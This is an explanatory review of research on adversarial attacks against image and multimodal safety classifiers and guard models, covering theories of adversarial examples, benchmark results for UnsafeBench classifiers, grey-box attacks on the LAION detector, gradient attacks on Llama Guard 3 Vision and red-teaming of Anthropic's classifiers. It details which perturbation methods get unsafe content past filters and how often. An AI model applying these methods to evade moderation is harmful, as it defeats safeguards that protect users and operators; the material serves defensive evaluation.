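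Gradients don't always reveal a classifier's errors. Some networks have gradients close to zero around a picture even though they misclassify very similar pictures. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a weak classifier look strong in a test.

### Pixels and words

This depends on inputs that can change by small amounts. A stored pixel has only 256 possible values, but the steps between them are small enough that the gradient still predicts the effect of changing a pixel by one or two steps.

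Text can't be changed in such small steps. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences and that a discrete input has no gradient. A language model converts each word into a vector, and an attacker can calculate a gradient for that vector. But a slightly altered vector usually matches no word, and the nearest real word may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect of substituting it. The attacker therefore has to try actual words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word prompt has about a million variants that differ in a single word, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

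*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) explains that because people notice a changed word, attacks on text usually have to preserve the meaning of a sentence instead of being invisible. It is much harder to check automatically whether two sentences mean the same thing than whether every pixel has changed by at most ε.

These difficulties show up in practice. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes the available methods for optimising text as weak and computationally demanding, and leaves open whether better ones would follow. *Position* (2025) reports that people writing prompts by hand were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Both papers study language models that answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers that screen prompts.

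An attacker can still use gradients to alter the image given to a guard model that reads both an image and text, but the more the verdict depends on the text, the less the attacker can achieve through the image alone. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) give the attacker a separate budget for each input. They add that developers often take the image encoder from an existing model, and that the encoder keeps that model's weaknesses.

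Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video. This fits the view that systems are easier to attack through images, though it also reflects what researchers chose to study.

### Near-linearity in many dimensions

The 10,000-input example shows how small changes can add up to a large one, but not why accurate networks end up with weights that allow this.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny, scattered "pockets" that ordinary pictures almost never fall into. But when Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture steadily along the direction of the one-step method, the wrong labels appeared over long, unbroken stretches.

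This theory also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on two other models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a strongly non-linear model, the figure was only 54.3%.

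The best-known criticism comes from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that adding pixels increases the ordinary score as well as the attacker's shift, so the ratio between the two need not change. When they enlarged pictures of digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier was no easier to fool. They also built a linear classifier that had no adversarial examples. Its pictures were 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and solid black or white on the right. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning the right half grey, which anyone would notice.

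Extending the 10,000-input example shows when each side is right. Suppose that in unsafe pictures each input differs from a neutral value by an average of 0.005 in the direction of its weight, and in safe pictures by 0.005 in the opposite direction. Each input also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a single input reveals almost nothing. Combined, the 10,000 inputs give unsafe pictures an average score of +0.5 and safe ones −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one picture in a million. But the attacker can still shift any score by 1.0, which turns +0.5 into −0.5, and can therefore get nearly every unsafe picture labeled "safe".

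In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images, each useful pixel is 0.5 away from the midpoint, so moving it by 0.01 has almost no effect. The number of pixels therefore matters less than how much evidence each one carries. A classifier is at risk when it relies on many signals, each smaller than ε.

Tanay and Griffin proposed another explanation, based on the fact that real pictures vary in only some of the ways that pixels can. A classifier can separate its training pictures with a boundary that tilts along a direction in which they hardly vary, and so passes very close to them. The classifier is still as accurate on ordinary pictures, but a small change in that direction moves a picture across the boundary.

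### Predictive features that people do not perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

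E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Each pixel in the thin-evidence example is useful because it agrees with the label by 0.005 on average, but it is not robust because an attacker can move it by 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues argue that real pictures contain many patterns like this, which help predict the label but which people don't perceive. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears or tails.

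Their main experiment tested whether such patterns carry real information. They took each training picture, chose a wrong class for it, and altered the picture slightly until a standard network gave it that class. They then stored it under the wrong label. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary pictures with the wrong names. They trained a fresh network on this collection and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures:

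| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random class as the label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible content will misclassify dogs as cats in the test. The fresh network could do well only by learning from the tiny alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures.

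Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that this is the only cause, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that contain no such useful patterns. People also sometimes seem to perceive the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people shown certain kinds of adversarial examples agreed with the machine's label well above chance. It also discusses whether the patterns are real properties of the world or artefacts. The answer matters little to someone relying on a filter, because an attacker can reverse a predictive artefact as easily as a real property.

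Linearity and predictive features are compatible explanations, as the thin-evidence example shows, but they suggest different remedies. If linearity is the main problem, engineers should change the network, but if the data are, training the same design on different pictures should make it more robust. Ilyas and colleagues found some support for the second view. They used a robust network to make training pictures that contained mainly robust features, and ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect a more accurate safety classifier to be harder to mislead.

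### Explanations from geometry

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable in spaces with many dimensions, because even a small set of errors can lie close to most points. These proofs assume that pictures spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this argument by shrinking high-resolution pictures to a range of sizes. They found that real classes of pictures are tightly concentrated, increasingly so at higher resolutions, which contradicts the assumption. Attacks still got easier as resolution rose, on every kind of network they tried. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect with enlarged digits, perhaps because enlarging a digit adds pixels but little new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues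 leave open whether the effect comes from geometry and data or from the design of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the input space a network assigns to a single class. Natural pictures of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent ways. The inputs that a standard network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways, and most looked like noise. The result was similar for CLIP, which many safety classifiers depend on, even for a meaningless string of letters. If a class fills nearly the whole space, every picture is close to an input that the network assigns to that class.

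Across 18 networks, those with narrower classes were harder to fool. The sampling method may partly produce this correlation. Salvatore and colleagues began each sample from random noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident, so samples from an easily fooled network will still be mostly noise, which varies in every direction and makes the classes look wider.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest another cause. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can disturb one feature a lot by slightly activating many others. In very small networks, increasing the overlap made attacks more effective. In a full-sized image network, Gorton and Lewis could only test the reverse, and found signs that making the network more robust reduced the overlap. They say researchers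 have reached no consensus on the basic mechanism, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also call the question open in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*.

Training may not find a robust classifier even if one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and could be identified from enough examples, but no algorithm in a broad class can find it efficiently. This result shows only that such problems exist, and it is unknown whether recognising unsafe pictures is one of them.

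## What tests of image classifiers found

Qu and colleagues also tested how well the classifiers in UnsafeBench handle altered images. They tested the five conventional classifiers (Q16, MultiHeaded, the Stable Diffusion filter, the LAION detector and NudeNet) and two general vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They left out GPT-4V because its gradients are unavailable, so the results don't show how robust it is.

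### Seven classifiers on the same budget

For each classifier, the researchers randomly selected 500 images it had classified correctly, altered them, and measured its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly. They repeated this three times with new random selections and averaged the results. A score of 1.000 means the classifier was right about every altered image.

The budget was ε = 0.01, the same as in the 10,000-input example above, and people can hardly see changes of this size.

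Qu and colleagues altered the pictures in four ways. They added random noise as a comparison, and used the one-step and iterative methods from the previous section. The iterative method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the repeated-gradient test below. The fourth method, DeepFool, also works in steps, but at each step it estimates where the nearest boundary between the two labels lies and moves the picture towards it.

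In each cell below, the first number is for real-world pictures and the second for AI-generated ones.

| Classifier | Random noise | One step | Repeated gradient | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.497 / 0.313 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0.170 / 0.115 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.707 / 0.474 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.321 / 0.157 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.353 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.047 / 0.069 |
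| LAION detector | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.451 | 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.423 / 0.325 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.092 / 0.082 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 / 0.959 | 0.784 / 0.648 | 0.712 / 0.587 | 0.458 / 0.469 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.621 / 0.648 | 0.472 / 0.565 | 0.163 / 0.324 |

Under the repeated-gradient test, none of the five conventional classifiers kept more than 0.003 of its correct answers (one or two pictures in 500). Random noise within the same budget changed almost none of their answers. The standard deviation across the three draws was at most 0.04.

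This result is expected because many small changes add up, and it held for every conventional design. The rounding in the Stable Diffusion filter's code did not protect it, and neither did its accuracy. The filter scored best of the five on real-world sexual images, but in the repeated-gradient test the attack succeeded on every picture.

### What the published averages hide

Qu and colleagues summarise each classifier's robustness as the average of all four columns. That average includes random noise, which no attacker with access to gradients would choose, and so it makes the classifiers look more robust than they are. For real-world pictures, the figures compare as follows:

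| Classifier | Published average | Average without random noise | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.417 | 0.223 | 0.002 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.507 | 0.343 | 0.001 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.413 | 0.217 | 0.000 |
| LAION detector | 0.507 | 0.342 | 0.001 |
| NudeNet | 0.299 | 0.066 | 0.000 |
| LLaVA | 0.725 | 0.651 | 0.458 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.563 | 0.419 | 0.163 |

The last column is the most useful, because an attacker can pick whichever method works best. Robustness could be even lower than that column shows, since an attacker can also try several methods on the same picture. On real-world pictures, the three gradient-based methods changed 21.6%, 28.8% and 54.2% of LLaVA's answers. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so in principle the three methods together could have changed its answer on every picture. They probably worked on many of the same pictures, but Qu and colleagues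 don't report how many answers stayed the same under all three.

Qu and colleagues call NudeNet the most vulnerable classifier and advise developers to build on large pre-trained models such as CLIP instead of training a small network from scratch. NudeNet has the lowest average, but the ranking of the conventional classifiers comes entirely from the one-step and DeepFool tests. In the repeated-gradient test at ε = 0.01, the four classifiers built on CLIP did as badly as NudeNet, so using CLIP made no practical difference against an attacker willing to recalculate the gradient. The one-step results suggest that NudeNet takes less effort to mislead, which might matter against a careless attacker or one limited to smaller perturbations.

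In the same comparison, Qu and colleagues found that MultiHeaded kept about 71% of its correct answers on real-world pictures under the one-step method, but only 0.1% under the repeated-gradient method. An operator who ran only the one-step test would greatly overestimate how well the classifier resists attack.

### Errors in both directions

The 500 pictures in each draw could be safe or unsafe, so robust accuracy combines missed detections with false alarms. For an output safety classifier, missed detections are usually the bigger concern.

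The mix of safe and unsafe pictures hardly matters for the conventional classifiers. Even if only 40% of a sample were unsafe, and all the pictures still classified correctly under attack were among them, a robust accuracy of 0.003 would mean that the classifier kept fewer than 1% of its detections. The mix could matter a great deal for LLaVA, because if 70% of its sample were safe, it could score 0.70 by classifying every safe picture correctly and missing every unsafe one. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published score can't rule it out.

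Robust accuracy also leaves out the pictures that a classifier got wrong before the attack. A classifier that normally catches 60% of unsafe pictures, and keeps 70% of those detections under attack, catches 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of all unsafe pictures when attacked. Operators need this combined figure, which UnsafeBench doesn't provide.

### Why the vision-language models did better

LLaVA and InstructBLIP kept far more of their answers under attack than the conventional classifiers did. Some of the difference may come from the test. A conventional classifier has only two answers, so pushing it away from one pushes it towards the other. A vision-language model can write any sentence, so a picture that pushes it away from "the image is safe" may just make it write about something else. Qu and colleagues therefore searched for changes that would make the model give the opposite verdict. They trained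 a separate language model to decide which verdict each answer gave.

That is a harder target. The search also aimed only for a clear opposite verdict, not an unclear one. In a real service, the effect of an unclear verdict would depend on whether the operator blocks or passes the picture.

The repeated-gradient search may also not have been thorough. DeepFool misled both models more often with the same budget and maximum number of steps. On real-world pictures it brought InstructBLIP down to 0.163, compared with 0.472 for the repeated-gradient method. The repeated-gradient search therefore missed some effective changes within the budget, and a better search would presumably find more. LLaVA also uses a CLIP image encoder, the same kind as four of the classifiers that failed. Its true robustness may therefore be well below 0.712, which is the share of answers that survived one particular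 search.

LLaVA was also the only classifier that random noise noticeably affected. The noise changed about 5% of its answers, so some of its verdicts were evidently unstable even without a gradient-based attack. Still, the advantage of vision-language models may be partly real, and training can apparently increase it. PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA fine-tuned by Qu and colleagues, was much more robust in the same tests.

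### Real-world and AI-generated pictures

Six of the seven classifiers had a lower average score on AI-generated pictures than on real-world ones. The largest drop was MultiHeaded's, from 0.507 to 0.408. For the conventional classifiers, this difference again comes from the weaker tests, because the repeated-gradient method reduced scores to almost zero on both kinds of picture. The difference would therefore matter mainly against an attacker who makes little effort.

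Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' confidence, meaning the probability a classifier gives to its chosen label. In four conventional classifiers, confidence tended to be lower for pictures whose labels the attacks changed than for those whose labels stayed the same, and lower for AI-generated pictures than for real-world ones. The researchers conclude that AI-generated pictures lie closer to the boundary between labels, so a smaller change can move them across it.

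A linear classifier converts a picture's score, s, into a probability that the picture is unsafe with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a score of about 2.9, and a probability of 0.55 to a score of about 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, both pictures are labeled unsafe, but the first picture's score must shift about 15 times as far to change the label.

Confidence doesn't fully explain the difference, because the LAION detector's typical confidence was nearly the same for real and AI-generated pictures, yet attacks succeeded more often on the AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues point to the loss, which the one-step method raised more on AI-generated pictures. This explanation is weaker because the attack works by raising the loss, so a larger rise is nearly the same fact as a higher success rate. It also leaves open why these pictures are more sensitive.

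They also attribute the drop in robustness to the training data, as they did the differences in accuracy. MultiHeaded doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was trained only on AI-generated images, yet its robustness fell the most.

InstructBLIP was the clear exception, as it was more robust on AI-generated pictures in all three gradient-based tests. DeepFool left 0.324 of its answers intact on those pictures, compared with 0.163 on real-world ones. AI-generated pictures are therefore not easier to attack for every classifier. InstructBLIP may have been more confident about them, which would fit the confidence explanation, but Qu and colleagues analysed confidence only for conventional classifiers. Its accuracy does little to explain the result. Its overall F1 was higher on AI-generated pictures (0.589, against 0.520), but a larger share of those pictures were unsafe, which tends to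 raise F1 by itself. LLaVA's F1 rose much more, from 0.426 to 0.634, yet its robustness fell in two of the three tests.

The sampling may also have affected the results. Each classifier was tested only on images it had classified correctly, so the mix of safe and unsafe images could differ between classifiers and between the two sources. The mix affects a classifier's robust accuracy if one label is easier to flip than the other, which seems to be true of at least one of these classifiers.

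### When the attacker knows only the encoder

Qu and colleagues gave the attacker access to the whole classifier, but an operator who builds on CLIP may keep the small network on top of it private. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this secrecy protects against attacks.

The researchers used the LAION detector. LAION had trained the detector's small network on about 240,000 pictures and used the detector to remove about 176 million pictures, roughly 3% of the total, from its LAION-5B collection. Someone who could mislead the detector might therefore get unsafe pictures into a future collection that developers would use to train new models.

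In Croce and colleagues' grey-box test, the attacker has the encoder but not the small network, and so can't calculate the gradient of the detector's score but can calculate how each pixel affects the embedding. The researchers used this to look for small changes that moved an unsafe picture's embedding towards those of safe pictures. If the embedding ends up among them, the network has little basis for classifying the picture as unsafe, because the embedding is its only input. They also ran the test from safe to unsafe, then repeated both versions with an attacker who knows the whole detector.

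| What the attacker knows | Unsafe pictures judged unsafe | Safe pictures judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| The encoder only | 28.2% | 13.1% |
| The whole detector | 0% | 0% |

Knowing the encoder was enough to get most unsafe pictures past the detector, so an operator can't rely on keeping the small network private. Secrecy still helped somewhat, because the detector caught more than a quarter of the altered pictures, and an attacker without the small network can't check in advance which ones it will catch. This grey-box case is hypothetical for LAION's own detector, because LAION published the small network too.

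The safe pictures changed label more often than the unsafe ones, which is the kind of difference that a combined score like UnsafeBench's hides.

The budget here was 8/255 (about 0.031), roughly three times the one in UnsafeBench. The larger budget probably doesn't explain the 0%, since UnsafeBench had already brought the same detector to 0.001 or less with the smaller budget and different pictures. It may explain some of the fall to 28.2%. Neither study ran the grey-box test at 0.01, where more detections would probably survive.

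Croce and colleagues also tried a detector with no trained network on top of its encoder. It gives a new picture the label of the most similar picture in a labelled pool. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this detector recognised 99.4% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 4.2% afterwards, although the attacker never saw the pool. A private pool therefore seems to protect a detector even less than a private network does, but the comparison is rough because the two detectors used different versions of CLIP.

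Combining several encoders didn't help either. Croce and colleagues tested DreamSim, which combines three, on a version of the task with an extra label for borderline pictures. Under attack, its detection of unsafe pictures fell from 95.6% to 5.4%. The attacker knew all three encoders, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an operator kept one secret. In the same experiments, CLIP encoders that the researchers had trained to resist such attacks kept most of their detections.

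Croce and colleagues describe these experiments as a proof of concept in an artificial setting. Their attacker alters a finished picture and submits it directly to the detector, as in UnsafeBench. This is realistic for someone who uploads pictures to a website that a data collector will later copy, but much less so for users of an image generator.

### Tests and missing tests from 2026

The classifiers in these studies are several years old, but researchers still rely on some of them. Han and Lee, who trained image generators to avoid unsafe content, used NudeNet and an OpenAI moderation service to calculate the training reward. Because a generator might learn to satisfy those detectors without becoming safer, they also checked its pictures with Q16, which wasn't used in the reward. Their method still outperformed the alternatives. This result supports their method, but it doesn't show that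 NudeNet or Q16 is hard to mislead on purpose.

Other kinds of image classifier still fail in the same way. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) tested five existing detectors that judge whether a picture is real or AI-generated. Under the repeated-gradient method with a budget of 8/255, three could no longer separate real pictures from generated ones at all, and the other two misclassified nearly everything. The result is only indirect evidence about safety classifiers, which detect unsafe content rather than AI-generated pictures, but both kinds of classifier choose between two labels.

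For the newest guard models, the evidence is thin. The reports on three recent guards that can judge pictures contain no gradient-based test.

The oldest of the three is *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's report on its guard of that name. It describes the guard as robust and its training data as adversarial. The adversarial data are pictures made from prompts that had caused an earlier Google guard to make mistakes. Training on them raised F1 on Google's own test from 0.913 to 0.937 for dangerous content and from 0.823 to 0.850 for violence, and left it unchanged for sexual content. These pictures are hard to judge because of what they show, not because anyone had calculated changes to their pixels, so the gains don't measure the guard's resistance to gradient-based attacks.

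*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA guard that reads text and images together. The paper reports tests of harmful content detection in combined text and images, text-only safety, performance across languages (which it calls "multilingual robustness"), adherence to custom policies, false alarms and speed. It doesn't test altered images. NVIDIA releases the guard's weights, so an attacker could mount a white-box attack on a service that runs it unmodified.

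Calvi and colleagues evaluated Shieldstral on 16 benchmarks, including unaltered pictures from UnsafeBench. Their report doesn't include a gradient-based test, though one would be easy to run because Shieldstral answers directly.

All three guards are vision-language models, like LLaVA and InstructBLIP, so even without tests there is some reason to expect them to be more robust than a small network on CLIP. But UnsafeBench's results for those two models varied too much with the method of attack to give a reliable estimate of a new guard's robustness.

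Such tests are possible for guards. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Meta published one for an earlier model, Llama Guard 3 Vision. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite error, in which small changes make a guard flag safe pictures as unsafe.

A detector that scores well on gradient-made pictures aimed at another model may still fail on pictures optimised against the detector itself. *SelfGuard* (2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks, inputs that trick an AI model into ignoring its safety rules. In its developers' tests on jailbreak pictures made with the repeated-gradient method, it scored above 0.96 at every budget, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But attackers normally make such pictures to mislead the AI model that will answer them, and a detector may recognise them easily because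 they carry traces of that attack. The developers' reports on the three new guards give no scores for pictures optimised against the guard itself, so an operator who plans to rely on one would have to run that test.

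## What tests of text and text-image classifiers found

Meta has published a gradient-based test of one of its own guards, Llama Guard 3 Vision. The guard checks conversations in which a user sends a chat model text and a picture and the model replies in text. Meta made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 Vision, a general vision-language model. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) measured how often altered pictures and altered text got harmful conversations past the guard.

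### Judging a prompt and judging a response

The guard has two tasks. In prompt classification, it receives only the user's text and picture and labels the request safe or unsafe. In response classification, it also receives the chat model's reply and labels that reply.

Prompts are harder to judge than responses, even without an attack. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects. Whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means, and the response will often make that clear. On Meta's own test set, the guard caught 62.3% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless ones. It caught 91.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones.

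### Altered pictures and altered text

In Meta's tests, the attacker tried to get the guard to label a harmful prompt or response as safe. The researchers gave the attacker full white-box access because Meta publishes the guard's weights. They also let the attacker know exactly which harmful reply the chat model would give.

The researchers used two sets of 100 harmful conversations. In the first set, every prompt included a picture, and they altered only the picture. The second set contained only text, and they altered either the user's prompt or the chat model's reply.

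| What the guard judged | What the attacker altered | Judged safe before | Judged safe after | Detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a picture | Picture, ε = 8/255 | 21% | 70% | 38% |
| Prompt with a picture | Picture, no effective limit | 21% | 82% | 23% |
| Response, picture in the prompt | Picture, ε = 8/255 | 6% | 22% | 83% |
| Response, picture in the prompt | Picture, no effective limit | 6% | 27% | 78% |
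| Text-only prompt | User's prompt | 4% | 72% | 29% |
| Text-only response | User's prompt | 16% | 30% | 83% |
| Text-only response | The response itself | 16% | 75% | 30% |

The last column follows from the two before it if no attack made the guard catch a response it had missed. For example, the guard caught 94 of the 100 harmful responses before the small changes to the pictures and 78 after, so it kept 78/94, or 83%, of its detections.

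With only 100 conversations in each set, most of these percentages could be off by eight or nine points in either direction. Chance could therefore explain the difference between 22% and 27%, but not the one between 22% and 70%.

Altered text got prompts past the guard about as often as altered pictures did, although words are harder to optimise than pixels. The text changes were easier to notice, because the attack adds words that need not make sense, while a picture altered within 8/255 looks much the same to a person. Chi and colleagues suggest screening for unnatural text, but think a more sophisticated attack could probably get past the screen.

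### Who controls the input that decides the verdict

The guard kept between 23% and 38% of its detections when the attacker altered the content being judged, compared with between 78% and 83% when the attacker altered only the context. Chi and colleagues conclude that, when classifying responses, the guard relies mainly on the response itself and is largely unaffected by attacks on the prompt.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a guard adds a picture score and a text score and blocks anything with a positive total. The attacker can lower the picture score by at most 1.5. For a prompt with a vague question, the picture might score 0.7 and the text 0.3. The attack can lower the total from 1.0 to −0.5, so the prompt passes. For a response that spells out the harm, the picture might score 0.2 and the text 2.0. The attack can then lower the total only from 2.2 to 0.7, so the guard still blocks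 the response. Real guards combine their inputs in more complicated ways, but strong evidence in an input the attacker can't change can still outweigh changes to one the attacker controls.

Meta's training data may have strengthened this effect. Chi and colleagues added text-only conversations paired with dummy pictures, which carried no information about the right label. The guard may have learned to give pictures less weight as a result, though the researchers did not test this.

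The model underlying Llama Guard 3 Vision may also be fairly robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* found that altering pictures reduced a Llama 3.2 Vision model's accuracy on questions about them less than it reduced LLaVA's. But that robustness can't explain why Llama Guard 3 Vision kept 83% of its detections on responses and only 38% on prompts, because it used the same weights for both.

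A classifier that relies on text for ordinary inputs may still be easy to mislead through images. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers of hateful memes in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*. The classifiers depended heavily on the text, but altering the image caused more errors than altering the text. The score can have a large gradient with respect to an input that normally contributes little to it, and an image gives an attacker far more values to adjust than a short caption does.

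Guards also differ in how far they judge a response separately from its prompt. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that training a guard only to give a one-word verdict encourages it to use shortcuts, including features of the prompt that often accompany harmful replies. They revealed prompts to several text guards a little at a time and tracked each guard's confidence. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the decision. If a guard takes such shortcuts when judging replies, the person who writes the prompt has more influence over the verdict. With Meta's guard, altering only the user's text raised the share of harmful responses it missed from 16% to 30%.

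### Why Meta calls the figures an upper bound

Chi and colleagues consider their results "a reasonable upper-bound" for the guard's weaknesses in practice, mainly because they assumed an unusually well-informed attacker. In a real service, the guard would block the harmful reply, so the attacker would never see it and could not tailor the changes to it.

The 75% figure assumes that an attacker can alter the chat model's reply, which is even less realistic. The attacker would have to get past the model's safety training and then make it output a particular string of text. They would have to choose that string without seeing the reply, or find one that works after any reply.

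These are good reasons to think that most users would succeed less often. They are weaker for a service that runs a public chat model, because an attacker could run the same model themselves and get a fair idea of its replies. They also concern only the attacker's knowledge. As in the tests of image classifiers, the search may have missed changes that would have worked, so a more thorough search could produce higher figures even with the same knowledge.

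The results without an effective limit do not settle this either. Raising the budget from 128/255 to 255/255, which allows any picture, changed neither the 82% for prompts nor the 27% for responses. The remaining conversations may have been harmful because of their text alone, in which case no picture would have helped, or the search may have stopped before finding a picture that worked.

### What carries over to generated pictures

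Llama Guard 3 Vision judges text replies, and Meta did not test it on judging generated pictures. Chi and colleagues write that it "is not meant to be used as an image safety classifier". In *OmniGuard*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran it on three collections of pictures, including UnsafeBench, without any conversation, and it labeled every picture safe. Its accuracy was between 55.8% and 75.0% only because that share of the pictures was safe. If an operator used it to screen an image generator's output, it would probably block almost nothing, so an attacker would not need a gradient-based attack.

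The guard's fairly good results on responses therefore don't carry over to an output safety classifier that sees only the picture. In Meta's test, the reply contained most of the evidence and the picture provided context. An image classifier's evidence comes entirely from pixels, which the attacker may be able to change.

Checking a caption is more like classifying a response than classifying a prompt. How vulnerable the check is depends on where the caption comes from. If a captioning model writes it from the finished picture, the attacker can influence the text only through the picture, and Meta's tests don't measure how hard that is. If the caption is rewritten from the user's prompt, the user has much more influence over the wording, and the rise from 4% to 72% for altered prompts is a closer guide to the risk.

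A caption check also misses whatever the caption leaves out. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that two text-only guards blocked none of 300 inputs whose content was in a picture, whether harmful or harmless, because the guards never received the picture.

Prompt classification most resembles the first check in a picture-editing service, where a user uploads a photo and describes the change they want. The user controls both the photo and the text, as in the test where missed detections rose from 21% to 70%. The exact figures would differ because Meta did not train its guard on editing requests, but altered uploads would probably still be a weakness.

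Meta's results are harder to apply to joint checks on a prompt and the picture made from it. A user who can't alter the finished picture directly controls only the prompt, which is context for judging the picture. Someone who can alter the picture, for example before uploading it to another site that runs the same check, controls the content being judged. Meta's results suggest that this person would be much better at evading the check. The prompt might still contain enough evidence to block the picture, but only if the site has the original prompt and the person can't replace it with a harmless one.

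### Whether adding the prompt helps

Giving a classifier the prompt provides more evidence, but also gives the attacker another way to influence the verdict. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from human testers attacking text classifiers, rather than from gradient-based attacks. The AI company Anthropic had been protecting its chat models with one classifier for prompts and another for replies alone. Some attackers got the model to write coded replies that looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that assesses each reply together with its prompt.

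The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 queries, and two in the new one in 226,000, about half the rate. These counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. A later, cheaper system that, like the new one, judged replies together with their prompts had five in 569,000 queries. That is almost the same rate as the new system's, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the testers worked under different terms and with different questions, so the comparison is not exact.

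The prompt helped here because it revealed the meaning of the reply, which the attackers were hiding. This fits the earlier FVH-Bench result, where Llama Guard 4 caught far more of the harmful pictures when it was also given the prompt. Neither result shows that a joint check resists gradient-based attacks. Cunningham and colleagues' testers could only send requests and see the responses.

### Llama Guard 4 and other later guards

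Llama Guard 4, the successor to Llama Guard 3 Vision, also judges prompts and replies. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to leave out the reply when the guard judges a prompt, and to include both the prompt and the reply when it judges a reply. Meta states that the guard is not designed to classify pictures on their own and does not support AI-generated pictures. Its poor scores on UnsafeBench and on AI-generated pictures therefore come from uses that Meta advises against.

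Meta's model card *Llama Guard 4 12B* warns that attacks may get past the guard but gives no figures for them. Without an attack, in conversations with one picture, the guard caught 41% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. According to the card, the share of harmful replies caught was 10 points higher than for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which must therefore have caught about 31%.

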